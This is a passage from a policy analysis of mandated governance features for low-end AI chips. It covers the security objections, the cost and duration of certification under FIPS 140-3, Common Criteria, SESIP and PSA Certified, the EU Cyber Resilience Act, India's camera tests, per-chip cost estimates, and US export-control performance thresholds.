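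All of this is easier for Apple, which controls the iPhone's firmware from start to finish. The vendor of a cheap camera chip can only fix its own code and pass the fix to camera makers. Each maker then has to add it to its firmware, test and sign the result, and get it to the cameras. If a maker has gone out of business or abandoned the product, nobody may be able to sign the fix, even if the law requires updates. The chip vendor could keep the signing keys itself, but it would then have to test and approve firmware for thousands of products it did not design.

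CNAS wants a security module that forces users to install patches. That is reasonable in a data centre, where the operator has staff to install them. The same rule would turn off the accelerator in a camera whose maker has gone out of business and no longer supplies patches.

### Does a mandate make devices less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposed the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, on the grounds that a mandated mechanism would give attackers a new way in. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in government or military systems, or shut them down. Shutting down chips that a hospital relied on could kill people. Chips would also keep the flaw after their makers stopped supporting them. The bill's June 2026 text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, but the argument about shutdowns applies to any governance design that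 has one.

The center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Only one commercial phone ever used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption and lock the government out. The center wrongly describes the flaw as letting unauthorised people in through the government's back door. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will find ways round a mandated feature than that criminals will exploit it.

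CNAS replies that governance needs neither back doors nor secret monitoring. The chip's user would make a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and the hardware would let someone else check it. Companies already use the underlying features to protect themselves. Google, for example, checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. O'Gara and colleagues say some mechanisms could also help protect AI models from theft, but accept that careless designs could increase government surveillance.

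This reply works well for secure boot and firmware attestation. Most phones and laptops already have both, so a mandate would give attackers little new to exploit, and a camera that gained secure boot would be harder to infect. PKfail does not change this much, because a machine with a leaked platform key is roughly as exposed as one without secure boot, except that its owner wrongly believes it is safe. Wider use of attestation might have revealed the test keys sooner, since CERT/CC notes that many machines give remote parties no way to check their key lists.

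A meter that only sends reports does little for the owner's security. It adds code that could contain flaws, and an intruder might use its readings to learn when a device is busy. But because the meter cannot stop the chip, it gives an attacker no direct way to turn the chip off.

The center's objection is strongest against licences and caps. An attacker could stop every chip that depends on a licence server by keeping the server offline for longer than the licences last, without breaking into any chip. Year-long licences would make this much harder, but a regulator's refusal to renew one could then take up to a year to have any effect.

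Making chips refuse unapproved firmware could help or harm security, depending on who holds the keys. If the regulator's signature were enough, anyone who stole that key could install malicious firmware on chips from every vendor. Requiring signatures from both the vendor and the regulator would prevent this, but an urgent patch would then have to wait for the regulator, and owners whose vendor had closed could not install a fix from anyone else.

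## What would certification cost, and how long would it take?

Under the main US scheme, certifying a chip's security block costs roughly $200,000 the first time and takes about a year, or longer when the certifier has a backlog. Certifying later chips that reuse the block might cost a tenth as much. From December 2027, European law will require many low-end chips to meet basic security rules anyway, but manufacturers will mostly assess their own compliance, and the rules include neither attestation nor metering. India went further in 2025 and made laboratory tests compulsory for internet-connected cameras. Seven weeks after the deadline, its laboratories had finished testing a tenth of the pending applications.

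### What a certifier checks

A vendor that wants a certificate first writes down what its chip protects and against whom. An independent laboratory compares the design with that claim and tests the chip's cryptography on inputs with known correct outputs. For higher certification levels, the laboratory also reads the source code and attacks the chip, for example by disturbing its voltage. A certification body, often a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate for one version of the hardware and firmware.

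A regulator needs this outside check because vendors can be wrong about their own products, as many computer makers probably were in the PKfail case. A governance feature also gives vendors a reason to cheat, since some customers would pay extra for a chip whose meter under-reports.

Certificates don't rule out serious flaws. In 2024, researchers at the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from an Infineon security chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed in Infineon's cryptographic code for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, the main international certification scheme.

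### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the standard that the US and Canadian governments apply to cryptography in products they buy. It has four levels. Level 1 requires correct cryptography, Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, Level 3 adds stronger resistance to it, and Level 4 adds protection against abnormal voltage and temperature. Private laboratories do the testing. The US standards agency NIST (2026) then charges a fee to review each laboratory's report:

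| Submission | NIST fee from January 2026 |
|---|---|
| New module, Level 1 | $16,000 |
| New module, Level 2 | $17,000 |
| New module, Level 3 | $17,500 |
| New module, Level 4 | $19,000 |
| New random-number source | $5,500 |
| Update to an approved module | $5,500 |
| Smaller change, such as a fix for a known vulnerability | $2,500 |

NIST adds $1,000 to $4,000 for most reports that need extra review time. The Level 1 fee has doubled since October 2021, and the fees for a Level 3 root of trust with its own random-number source would be $23,000. Government fees are still a small part of the cost, however. Each laboratory sets its own prices, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an analyst's report on hardware security modules, estimates that fees, laboratory work and consultants together can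 easily exceed $200,000 over 18 to 30 months. Testing a small block in a camera chip might cost less than testing a hardware security module.

Much of that time used to be spent waiting. An October 2025 presentation by Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, showed modules in the queue for 13 to 15 months and gave a target of no queue by mid-2026. According to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that tracks certificates, one Intel module joined the list in June 2025, waited 250 days for its review to start, and took at least 341 days in all. An Amazon module took at least 377 days.

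The wait has since become much shorter. The list shrank from 205 modules in mid-August 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, 2026) to 182 on 24 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*, 2026). Only 12 of the modules that NIST displays by name were still waiting for a review to start. Eight of those had reached that stage within the previous four weeks, and the other four came from the memory maker SK hynix. About 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer NIST's comments, so delays now often come from the applicant's side.

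Even without a queue, review takes months. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, NIST and SafeLogic's laboratory were still resolving comments. Laboratory testing before submission adds several months, so a year is a reasonable estimate for a new module. ABI Research's figure of 30 months now looks too long unless the backlog returns.

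A certificate normally lasts five years. When the backlog was at its worst, NIST issued two-year interim certificates after a less rigorous review. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, says this review gave "reduced assurance". A governance regulator with a long queue would face the same choice between delay and weaker checks.

FIPS 140-3 covers only part of what a governance regulator needs. It tests a chip's cryptographic module, which doesn't include the neural processor. A chip could pass even if its owner could reset the record of how much AI computation the chip has done.

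### Common Criteria, SESIP and PSA Certified

Common Criteria suits governance better because it has no fixed list of functions. The vendor states its own security claims or adopts a standard set called a protection profile. A regulator could write a profile that covers the meter, the licence check and the refusal of unapproved firmware. Evaluation assurance levels, from 1 to 7, describe how thorough the evaluation is. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, describes how capable an attacker the product has withstood, from 1 to 5. The EU's version of Common Criteria, EUCC, grades AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 as "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 as "high".

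Laboratories quote for Common Criteria work case by case. Estimates for a moderately demanding evaluation commonly range from $100,000 to several hundred thousand dollars, and from six months to more than a year. A new protection profile takes longer. Germany passed a law in 2016 that required certified gateways for smart electricity meters. Like a chip's meter, these meters must resist tampering by the person whose consumption they record. The first gateway was certified in December 2018, but the general roll-out had to wait for the third, which was certified a year later.

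Two lighter schemes cover cheap connected devices. SESIP, from the industry body GlobalPlatform, adapts Common Criteria to chips and software platforms. It has five levels, from a self-assessment at level 1 to testing against the kinds of attack used on bank-card chips at level 5. PSA Certified, which Arm and several laboratories launched in 2019, is specifically about roots of trust. At Level 1, the vendor fills in a questionnaire and a laboratory checks it. At Level 2, the laboratory tests resistance to software attacks, and Level 3 adds physical attacks.

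PSA Certified keeps costs down by limiting the laboratory's time to roughly 25 working days at Level 2 and 35 at Level 3, or about $50,000 and $70,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. The limit also makes certification less useful for governance, because a determined owner can work on an attack for far longer than 35 days.

In the table, the FIPS 140-3 cost is ABI Research's estimate. The figures for the other schemes are rougher.

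| Scheme | Who tests | Cost of a first certificate | Duration | What triggers new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3, Levels 1–4 | Accredited laboratory, then NIST and its Canadian partner | About $200,000 | About a year | Changes to the module; expiry after five years |
| Common Criteria and EUCC | Licensed laboratory, then a certification body | $100,000 to several hundred thousand | Six months to over a year | Changes that affect security; expiry, after at most five years under EUCC |
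| SESIP, levels 1–5 | Licensed laboratory, then a certification body; self-assessment at level 1 | Tens of thousands at middle levels | A few months | Changes that affect security; expiry |
| PSA Certified, Levels 2–3 | Approved laboratory, then a certification body | $50,000–$70,000 for the laboratory | A few months | Changes to the root of trust |

Patches complicate certification under all four schemes because a certificate applies to particular firmware. If a vendor fixed three vulnerabilities a year for ten years and sent each fix to NIST separately, it would pay $75,000 in fees, not counting laboratory work. During each review, the vendor would also have to either leave a known flaw open or run firmware that the certificate doesn't yet cover.

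### Certifying one block for many chips

A vendor rarely has to certify a whole SoC. Qualcomm has seven entries on NIST's November list, all for individual parts such as an encryption engine or a random-number generator. Apple has entered the secure key store in its chips at Level 2, with physical protection at Level 3. Three memory companies have entered "sub-chip" modules, which are security blocks inside a larger chip.

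When a vendor puts an approved block into its next chip, the laboratory can reuse most of the earlier evidence and check only what has changed. NIST's $2,500 fee appears to cover such a move. For n chips with the same block, the total is:

total cost = first certificate + (n − 1) × cost of each reuse

If the first certificate costs $200,000 and each reuse costs $2,500 in fees and $20,000 in laboratory work, certifying ten chips would cost $402,500 instead of $2 million. The laboratory figure is an assumption, and it would be higher for a chip made on a different process, because resistance to physical attack depends partly on the layout.

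The other schemes also allow reuse. Makers of bank cards have long combined a certified chip with separately evaluated software, and GlobalPlatform designed SESIP so that a device maker can build on a chip's certificate. The European Commission has amended the EUCC rules to deal with products built on the same functional basis, and certifiers decide case by case whether they can treat such products as a series.

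A small vendor could save even more by buying a block that is already certified, but the certificate wouldn't cover the rest of the chip. A certified root of trust can't give a reliable reading if the designer has left a path to the neural processor that bypasses the counter, or if the device maker never burns the key into the fuses. Every new chip would still need a check of those connections. A flaw in a shared block can also affect every product that uses it, as the Infineon flaw affected many certified products.

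### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many low-end chips will soon have to meet security rules whether or not anyone adopts a governance mandate. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Makers have had to report attacks and serious incidents since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the design and update rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them.

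The Act requires manufacturers to assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make their default settings secure, and protect programs and data from unauthorised changes. It doesn't prescribe particular circuits, but secure boot is an obvious way to protect programs.

A product's class determines who assesses it. Most products are in the default class, which manufacturers assess themselves. In its *Cyber Resilience Act factsheet* (2022), the European Commission expected this class to cover 90 per cent of products. At the time, the Commission wanted outside assessment for all CPUs, but the final law is more lenient. It puts processors, microcontrollers and custom chips "with security-related functionalities" in class I of its "important" products. Manufacturers can still assess these chips themselves if they fully apply an official EU standard or hold a suitable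 EU certificate. Otherwise they must use an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers are in class II and always need an outside assessor.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines these classes in more detail. Security functions count if they help to secure something beyond the chip itself, and the regulation's examples include secure key storage and a secure boot chain. A product's class depends on its core function, so a smartphone does not become an "important" product because it contains an operating system or a password manager. Apple doesn't sell its phone chips separately, so it has to assess the iPhone as a whole.

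| Product as sold | Likely class | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | Default | No |
| Edge accelerator or microcontroller without security functions | Default | No |
| Processor, microcontroller or edge accelerator with security functions | Class I | Only if the maker doesn't fully apply a standard or hold a suitable certificate |
| Home security camera | Class I | Same |
| Tamper-resistant processor or microcontroller | Class II | Always |
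| Separate secure element | Critical | Always |

Adding governance features to a basic edge chip would therefore often move it from the default class to class I, and protecting a microcontroller strongly against its owner could move it to class II. Outside assessors (notified bodies) could become scarce, because every class I product without a certificate will need one if the official standards are late. Under the Act, member states should try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before they are most needed.

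The update duty shares the most cost with a governance mandate. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for as long as they expect the product to be in use, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Security updates are normally free, and each must stay available for at least ten years. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Vendors that sell in Europe will therefore need part of the maintenance team that a governance feature would require.

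In draft tables attached to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), the European Commission estimated that the Act would cost businesses about €31.5 billion: €13.1 billion for secure development, €10.6 billion for conformity assessment, and €7.8 billion for documents and reporting. Assessment could therefore account for about a third of the cost of compliance. The Commission compared the total with €294 billion a year in avoided damage from cyber incidents. The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, called the cost-benefit analysis incomplete and said that the draft did not adequately explain how robust the figures were. The Commission's proposal that September put the cost at up to €29 billion, about 2 per cent of the industry's turnover. These totals cover everything from games to firewalls, so they can't be converted into a cost per chip.

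### What a governance mandate would add

Attestation to a regulator, metering, and a regulator's say over firmware are all absent from the Cyber Resilience Act. A mandate would have to add them, along with protection against the owner and an outside check of every covered chip. In some places it would also conflict with the Act, which protects users from attackers and leaves users in charge of their devices:

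- **Updates.** Users must be able to opt out of automatic security updates and postpone them. A chip that stops working until its owner installs an update would take that choice away.
- **Firmware changes.** The Act protects programs from changes "not authorised by the user". Governance features also have to block changes that the user wants.
- **Data.** A product may process only the data that its intended purpose requires. A camera doesn't need to report its computation to a regulator in order to work as a camera.
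- **Availability.** Essential functions should remain available even after an incident, but an expired licence would switch some of them off.

These requirements apply only where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant, and EU lawmakers could write an exception for governance features. A single member state would have less freedom because the Act stops national governments from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for products on the market. A country could still try to justify a mandate on other grounds, such as national security.

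Reusing existing assessments would therefore save only part of the cost. A laboratory that had assessed a chip's secure boot for the Act could reuse those results, but it would have to test the meter and the chip's resistance to tampering by its owner separately. An existing certificate from one of the four schemes would probably not cover the meter either.

### India's tests for internet-connected cameras

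India's rules are the closest real case, because many connected cameras contain the kind of cheap AI chip that a low cutoff would cover. They apply to internet-connected security cameras made or imported since 9 April 2025. Manufacturers must send each model to an approved laboratory before selling it. The requirements include a tamper-proof enclosure, malware detection, encryption, secure boot and signed firmware. Reuters' *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025) reported that laboratories can ask for source code if a camera uses a non-standard communication protocol, and that officials can inspect factories abroad.

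India had tested cameras for government buyers since June 2024. The public sector accounts for 27 per cent of demand, according to the research firm Counterpoint, so the wider rule covered a market almost four times as large.

Official data showed 342 applications pending in India on 28 May 2025. Laboratories had completed tests on 35 of them, only one from a foreign company. The country's 15 laboratories could handle 28 applications at a time, each covering up to ten similar models, so the other 307 would take 11 rounds. If each round took a month, the last applicants would wait until the spring of 2026, even if nobody else applied.

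The backlog may be larger, judging by the industry's figures. Three manufacturers told officials that the market had about 6,000 camera models and that only a fraction had approval. At ten models per application, 6,000 models would need at least 600 applications. Officials had met 17 manufacturers on 3 April and refused their request for a delay, because the policy "addresses a genuine security issue".

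Manufacturers had an interest in making the rules sound harmful. The South Korean company Hanwha predicted that the industry would lose millions of dollars, and Vivotek, from Taiwan, warned that all current projects would stop. Infinova objected more specifically to sharing source code, to repeated factory audits and to new tests after firmware upgrades. The objection to new tests would apply equally to a governance certificate.

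There is less evidence about the effects on sales and prices. One camera retailer in Delhi told Reuters that slow approvals had cut his revenue by about half in a month. Reuters also found shelves in the same market full of popular cameras, probably because shops could still sell older stock. Reuters reported no change in prices. *India's Security-First Rules Reset Surveillance Systems Risk*, from the trade magazine Electronics For You, describes a move away from cheap, large-scale installations. This suggests higher prices, but the article doesn't measure them.

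The rules also changed which companies could sell. In 2025, China's Hikvision and Dahua had 30 per cent of the market and India's CP Plus had 48 per cent, by Counterpoint's estimate. The Chinese company Xiaomi said that officials delayed its application until it supplied more details about two Chinese contract manufacturers, although the published rules did not require this. India tightened the rules from 1 April 2026 and barred Chinese companies from selling these systems, according to *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026). Electronics For You gives the same date for the start of compulsory certification, so enforcement in 2025 may have been incomplete.

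A governance mandate could cause similar disputes, since Chinese and American chip makers would be reluctant to show their source code to laboratories in the other country. Testing chips instead of finished cameras would require fewer tests, because many camera models share a chip. A regulator could also avoid some of the backlog India had by accrediting laboratories before the deadline. India's IT ministry waited until six days before the rules took effect to tell manufacturers that it might accredit more.

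## What would all this add to the cost of one chip?

Governance features would add between 3 cents and about $1.14 to the cost of a flagship phone chip, at most 0.6 per cent of an assumed $200 price. They would add between 4 and 55 cents to a camera chip that sells for about $2, and 55 cents is more than the vendor's profit on the chip. A small firm that sold only 50,000 edge accelerators could pay $165 per chip, more than the chip's price. The difference comes mainly from one-off costs, which a phone-chip company can spread over tens of millions of chips.

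### The formula

added cost per chip = (added area × cost per good mm²) + (one-off cost ÷ lifetime sales) + key injection and support per chip

"Good" silicon is what remains after edge losses and defects. Lifetime sales are all the chips of one design that the vendor ever sells.

The middle term varies far more than the others. A one-off cost of $2 million adds 2 cents to each chip if 100 million are sold and $40 if 50,000 are sold. The largest root of trust considered here, at 2 mm², needs 68 cents' worth of silicon, even on the expensive process used for phone chips.

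Paying engineers to patch the firmware costs the same no matter how many chips the vendor sells, so the examples below include this expense in the one-off cost instead of the last term.

### Four products, low and high

The low case assumes a phone or laptop chip can keep its existing root of trust and needs only a counter and extra circuits around the neural processor. The camera chip and the edge accelerator each get a small new root of trust. Firmware and a reused certificate cost $1 million, and the vendor's existing staff handle the patches.

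In the high case, the regulator rejects the chip's existing security hardware, so every product needs a new 2 mm² block. The vendor also spends $8.2 million: $2 million on firmware, $200,000 on a first certificate and $6 million on three engineers for ten years. The high case also assumes lower sales. A dagger (†) marks an assumed input.

| Input (low case to high case) | Flagship phone SoC | Laptop processor | High-volume camera chip | Small firm's edge accelerator |
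|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added area | 0.02† to 2 mm² | 0.02† to 2 mm² | 0.5 to 2 mm² | 0.5 to 2 mm² |
| Cost per added mm²† | 34 cents | 43 cents | 4.4 cents | 7 cents |
| One-off cost and support† | $1m to $8.2m | $1m to $8.2m | $1m to $8.2m | $1m to $8.2m |
| Lifetime sales† | 100m to 20m | 30m to 5m | 100m to 20m | 500,000 to 50,000 |
| Keys and test time per chip† | 1 to 5 cents | 1 to 5 cents | 1 to 5 cents | 10 to 50 cents |
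| Selling price | $200† | $150† | $2.20 | $60† |

The silicon costs are based on the wafer prices given earlier and assumed die sizes of 100, 200, 10 and 50 mm². The camera chip's price comes from the sales of SigmaStar, a Chinese company that designs such chips. The accelerator's price is a guess, but $110 is an upper limit because Raspberry Pi launched a complete add-on board with Hailo's 26-trillion-operations-per-second chip at that price in 2024.

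| Product | Silicon | One-off cost and support | Keys and test time | Total | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone SoC, low | 0.7 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent | 3 cents | 0.01% |
| Phone SoC, high | 68 cents | 41 cents | 5 cents | $1.14 | 0.6% |
| Laptop processor, low | 0.9 cents | 3 cents | 1 cent | 5 cents | 0.03% |
| Laptop processor, high | 86 cents | $1.64 | 5 cents | $2.55 | 1.7% |
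| Camera chip, low | 2 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent | 4 cents | 2% |
| Camera chip, high | 9 cents | 41 cents | 5 cents | 55 cents | 25% |
| Edge accelerator, low | 4 cents | $2.00 | 10 cents | $2.14 | 4% |
| Edge accelerator, high | 14 cents | $164 | 50 cents | $165 | 274% |

The added cost per chip usually depends most on lifetime sales. In the accelerator's high case, raising sales from 50,000 to 500,000 saves almost $148 a chip, while shrinking the security block to 0.5 mm² saves about 10 cents. The flagship phone chip is an exception, because its vendor would save 33 cents a chip by selling 100 million instead of 20 million, but 67 cents if the regulator accepted the root of trust already in the chip.

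The share of a chip's price that goes to one-off costs is the one-off cost divided by the chip's lifetime revenue. Revenue is therefore a better measure than sales volume, which is the same for the camera chip and the phone chip even though their results are very different. The camera chip earns $220 million from 100 million sales at $2.20 each, as much as the phone chip would earn from 1.1 million sales.

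Real companies differ in the same way. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of chips and software for cars, shipped just over 4 million chip products in 2025 and had revenue of RMB 3.76 billion, or about $520 million. SigmaStar sold 30 times as many chips that year, all for security cameras, but its revenue from them was half of Horizon's. The high-case sum of $8.2 million is 1.6 per cent of Horizon's revenue and 3 per cent of SigmaStar's revenue from security cameras.

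The accelerator's high case is probably worse than most real cases. Selling 50,000 chips at $60 each brings in $3 million, while developing a chip on a modern process commonly costs tens of millions, so a product with such low sales would lose money even without a mandate. The firms most exposed are start-ups that hope their second chip will sell better than their first, and vendors with an old chip that still has a few customers.

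### What vendors charge and earn

Few companies publish prices for individual chips, but some publish enough data to work out an average. Rockchip's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives sales of 197.8 million chips and revenue of RMB 4.40 billion, or about RMB 22 a chip. That average includes simple power-management chips, so Rockchip's processors cost more than that on average. Ambarella's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives an average price of about $15. Quartr's *Amlogic (Shanghai) Co (688099) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives sales of over 174 million chips and revenue of RMB 6.79 billion for Amlogic, which designs chips for televisions and smart-home devices.

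Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. The table converts Chinese figures at RMB 7.2 to the dollar.

| Vendor and period | Average price | Gross margin | Gross profit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigmaStar, security-camera chips, 2025 | $2.20 | 32% | 71 cents |
| Rockchip, 2025 | $3.10 | 42% | $1.30 |
| Amlogic, 2025 | $5.40 | 38% | $2.06 |
| Ambarella, year to January 2026 | $15 | 59% | $8.90 |

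Phone-chip companies earn similar gross margins on much more expensive products. Futurum's *MediaTek Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by AI ASIC Ramp Visibility* reports that MediaTek expected a gross margin of about 46 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Qualcomm (2026) had revenue of $9.95 billion and cost of revenue of $4.67 billion in the quarter to June, a margin of 53 per cent. Its revenue includes patent licences, which cost almost nothing to supply. If all the costs come from its chips and other products, the margin on those products is about 45 per cent. Nvidia's gross margin is above 70 per cent, but it mostly reflects data-centre chips, so it is a poor guide to the margin on Jetson modules.

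A company with a high gross margin may still struggle to absorb a new cost, because it has to pay its engineers out of that margin. Ambarella has the highest gross margin in the table, at 59 per cent, but Reuters' *Ambarella FY2026 revenue rose 37.2% to USD 391 million* reports an operating loss of $82.5 million for the same year. At an average price of $15, Ambarella sold about 26 million chips, so its operating loss was roughly $3 per chip.

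Ambarella's sales are also spread across many designs. It has shipped about 45 million edge AI chips and offers 12 models, an average of fewer than 4 million per model, although the newest have only begun to sell. At that volume, one-off costs and support would add between 27 cents and $2.19 to a $15 chip. The lower figure is more likely for Ambarella because its chips already support secure boot.

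### Negligible or prohibitive?

Supporters of hardware governance can rightly say that the silicon costs only cents in some of the four products, and vendors can rightly say that some of the products sell too few units to recover the engineering cost.

For flagship phone chips, the added cost is negligible. Even if one-off costs and support were ten times the high figure, the total would be less than $5, or 2.4 per cent of the price. MediaTek could easily afford the $8.2 million, which is 0.04 per cent of its 2025 revenue of NT$596 billion (about $19 billion). The result is slightly worse for a laptop processor, but an extra $2.55 would not deter manufacturers from making one.

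The camera chip is the hardest to judge. The low case adds four cents, only 2 per cent of the price and well below the 5 to 10 per cent overhead that Aarne and Petrie use as an illustration for AI accelerators. But SigmaStar's net profit in 2025 was about 22 cents a chip across all its products. The low case would take almost a fifth of that, and the high case, 55 cents, would be two and a half times the profit. Whether the vendor can afford a mandate depends mainly on whether it needs a separate patching team for each design. If three engineers can look after five similar chips, the high case falls to about 31 cents.

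The cost is prohibitive for the small firm at 50,000 chips but bearable at 500,000. For one-off costs and support to stay below 5 per cent of revenue, a chip's lifetime revenue must be at least 20 times those costs. That is $20 million in the low case and $164 million in the high case, which many specialised edge chips will never reach.

### Cheap phones in a memory shortage

The phone market had little room for extra costs in 2026. S&P Global (2026) explains that memory makers were prioritising AI data centres, which reduced phone production and made components more expensive. Phone shipments in the September quarter fell 20 per cent to a 14-year low, according to Counterpoint figures in CNA's *Qualcomm's smartphone chip sales miss estimates, shares fall*. Analysts expected MediaTek's phone-chip revenue to fall 11 per cent over the year.

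Higher memory costs probably reduced margins most on cheap phones. According to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026), flagship phones were better able to absorb the increase, since a more expensive memory chip is a larger part of a cheap phone's price. These figures cover sales and costs, and phone makers rarely publish margins on their cheapest models, so the effect on those margins is an inference.

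Suppose a maker earns $10 before overheads on a $100 phone. A cheap phone uses a less advanced chip than a flagship, so the high case would add about 80 cents rather than $1.14. That would take 8 per cent of the maker's $10, which memory costs had already reduced. The low case would take about 0.3 per cent. Falling sales also raise the cost of the features per chip, because fewer chips share the one-off cost. If lifetime sales fall by 20 per cent, the one-off cost per chip rises by 25 per cent.

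The shortage has not hurt every maker of low-end chips. DigiTimes' *News tagged Rockchip* (2026) reports that Rockchip's revenue rose 40.6 per cent and its profit 62 per cent in the first half of 2026. Rockchip had warned in its annual report that memory could become so expensive that customers would buy fewer devices.

### Who would pay

The chip vendor pays first and then tries to raise its prices. Qualcomm's response to higher manufacturing costs in 2026 suggests how long this can take. In July, it announced that it was building those costs into its prices and that the changes would take effect gradually. By November, it expected the full benefit to its chip margins only in the second half of its 2027 financial year, roughly April to September 2027, according to *Qualcomm* (2026), a report from the German finance site Aktiencheck. The chip business's pre-tax profit was 24 per cent of revenue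 in the quarter to September 2026, down from 30 per cent a year earlier, though weak demand for phones and lower sales to Apple also contributed to the fall.

If Qualcomm needs about a year to pass on a cost, weaker vendors may not manage it at all. Makers of camera chips cut their prices by roughly 5 to 20 per cent in 2025 to compete with one another. A mandate would be easier to pass on than a cost that only one vendor faces, because it would affect all of them at once. But the cost per chip would differ between vendors. If the market leader's cost rises by 4 cents and a small rival's by 55, the leader's lower cost will largely determine the new price. The rival would have to absorb most of the other 51 cents or sell to customers who can't easily switch.

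Buyers could pay more for the feature than it costs to make. A vendor that wants to keep its gross margin has to raise the price by the added manufacturing cost divided by one minus the margin. At Rockchip's gross margin of 42 per cent, 10 cents of added silicon and testing would raise the price by 17 cents. Rockchip makes 98 per cent of its sales through distributors, and they and the device makers may add their own mark-ups.

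### Dropping a product or staying under the cutoff

A vendor with an older chip would compare the cost of compliance with what the chip can still earn. At unchanged prices, it is worth keeping the chip only if:

remaining sales × gross profit per chip after the new silicon and keys > new one-off cost

For a camera chip with a gross profit of 71 cents per chip and a million units left to sell, new silicon and keys would reduce the profit to 68 cents in the low case. The remaining units would then earn $680,000, which is less than the $1 million one-off cost, so the vendor would drop the chip. In the high case, the vendor would need to sell more than 14 million further chips to recover its money.

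Some of these chips would still sell at a higher price. A company that has designed a medical device or factory controller around a particular chip may pay several dollars more for it to avoid redesigning and retesting the product. Chips for consumer cameras would be more likely to lose sales, because camera makers switch chips more readily.

Designers could also avoid the rule by making a slightly slower chip. Suppose the cutoff is a TPP of 45. Counting only its neural processor, a chip that performs 6 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 48, and running the processor 10 per cent slower lowers the score to 43. A camera-chip vendor facing a cost of 55 cents would gain from this even if it had to cut its $2.20 price by 50 cents. A flagship phone vendor would be unlikely to give up a tenth of the processor's speed to save $1.14. Avoidance would therefore be most common among cheap chips,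 where compliance costs the most relative to price.

Nvidia already did this with a data-centre chip after US export controls tightened in 2022, selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links between chips. Low-end vendors could do it more easily, because many already sell chips at a range of speeds. Rockchip's neural processors come in groups of under 1 trillion, 1 to 3 trillion and 4 to 6 trillion operations per second. If the cutoff fell between two of these groups, Rockchip could keep selling the slower chips unchanged. It also sells an AI coprocessor that works alongside a main chip, so a device maker could combine two chips that each fall below the cutoff.

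### A shared block, or a later start

An open-source root of trust would help small vendors most if they shared its firmware, certificate and patches as well as its circuits. If 50 vendors split the $8.2 million equally and each spent another $300,000 on fitting the block into its own chip, each would pay $464,000. For the small firm with sales of 50,000, the added cost would fall from $165 to about $10 a chip, which is still a sixth of the chip's price. For a vendor selling 500,000 chips, it would be about $1.60 a chip. The 50 vendors and the $300,000 are assumptions, and somebody would have to organise the sharing.

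Large vendors could make similar savings across their own products. Rockchip lists at least 13 processor families in its annual report. If each needed $2.2 million of new firmware and certification, the total would be $28.6 million, about 30 per cent of the company's research and development spending in 2025. If Rockchip instead developed one block, then spent $200,000 adapting it to each further family and $22,500 on each reused certificate, the total would be about $4.9 million.

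Adding circuits to an existing chip costs more than including them in a new design because it requires new masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer. The cases above leave out this cost because they assume the vendor is already designing a new chip. If we assume that changing a 28 nm chip between redesigns costs $3 million for masks and engineering, the change adds 15 cents per chip if the vendor sells 20 million chips and $60 if it sells 50,000. A rule that applied only to new designs would avoid this expense and most of the withdrawals.

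Such a phase-in would delay the features, and the delay would be longest for the cheapest chips. Phone-chip companies release new flagships every year, so most new high-end phones could have the features within two or three years. Industrial chips can stay on sale for a decade or more, and vendors would have a reason to keep selling old designs for longer. A final date for sales of old designs would limit that, but vendors of slow-selling chips would then have to redesign or withdraw them after all.

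## How many products and vendors would a low performance cutoff cover?

A cutoff at a TPP of 4,800 would cover roughly 10 to 25 million chips a year, most of them data-centre accelerators from a few dozen vendors. A cutoff of 40 would also cover most new phones and personal computers, raising the total to between 0.9 and 1.8 billion chips a year. The number of vendors would grow far less, to perhaps 100 to 200, but many of the added vendors are Chinese companies that a US or allied rule could reach only indirectly. Most $2 camera chips score below 40 and would not be covered.

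### The thresholds in force

The US export rules define advanced AI chips in class 3A090. The full definition appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The definition uses both TPP and *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres.

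| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

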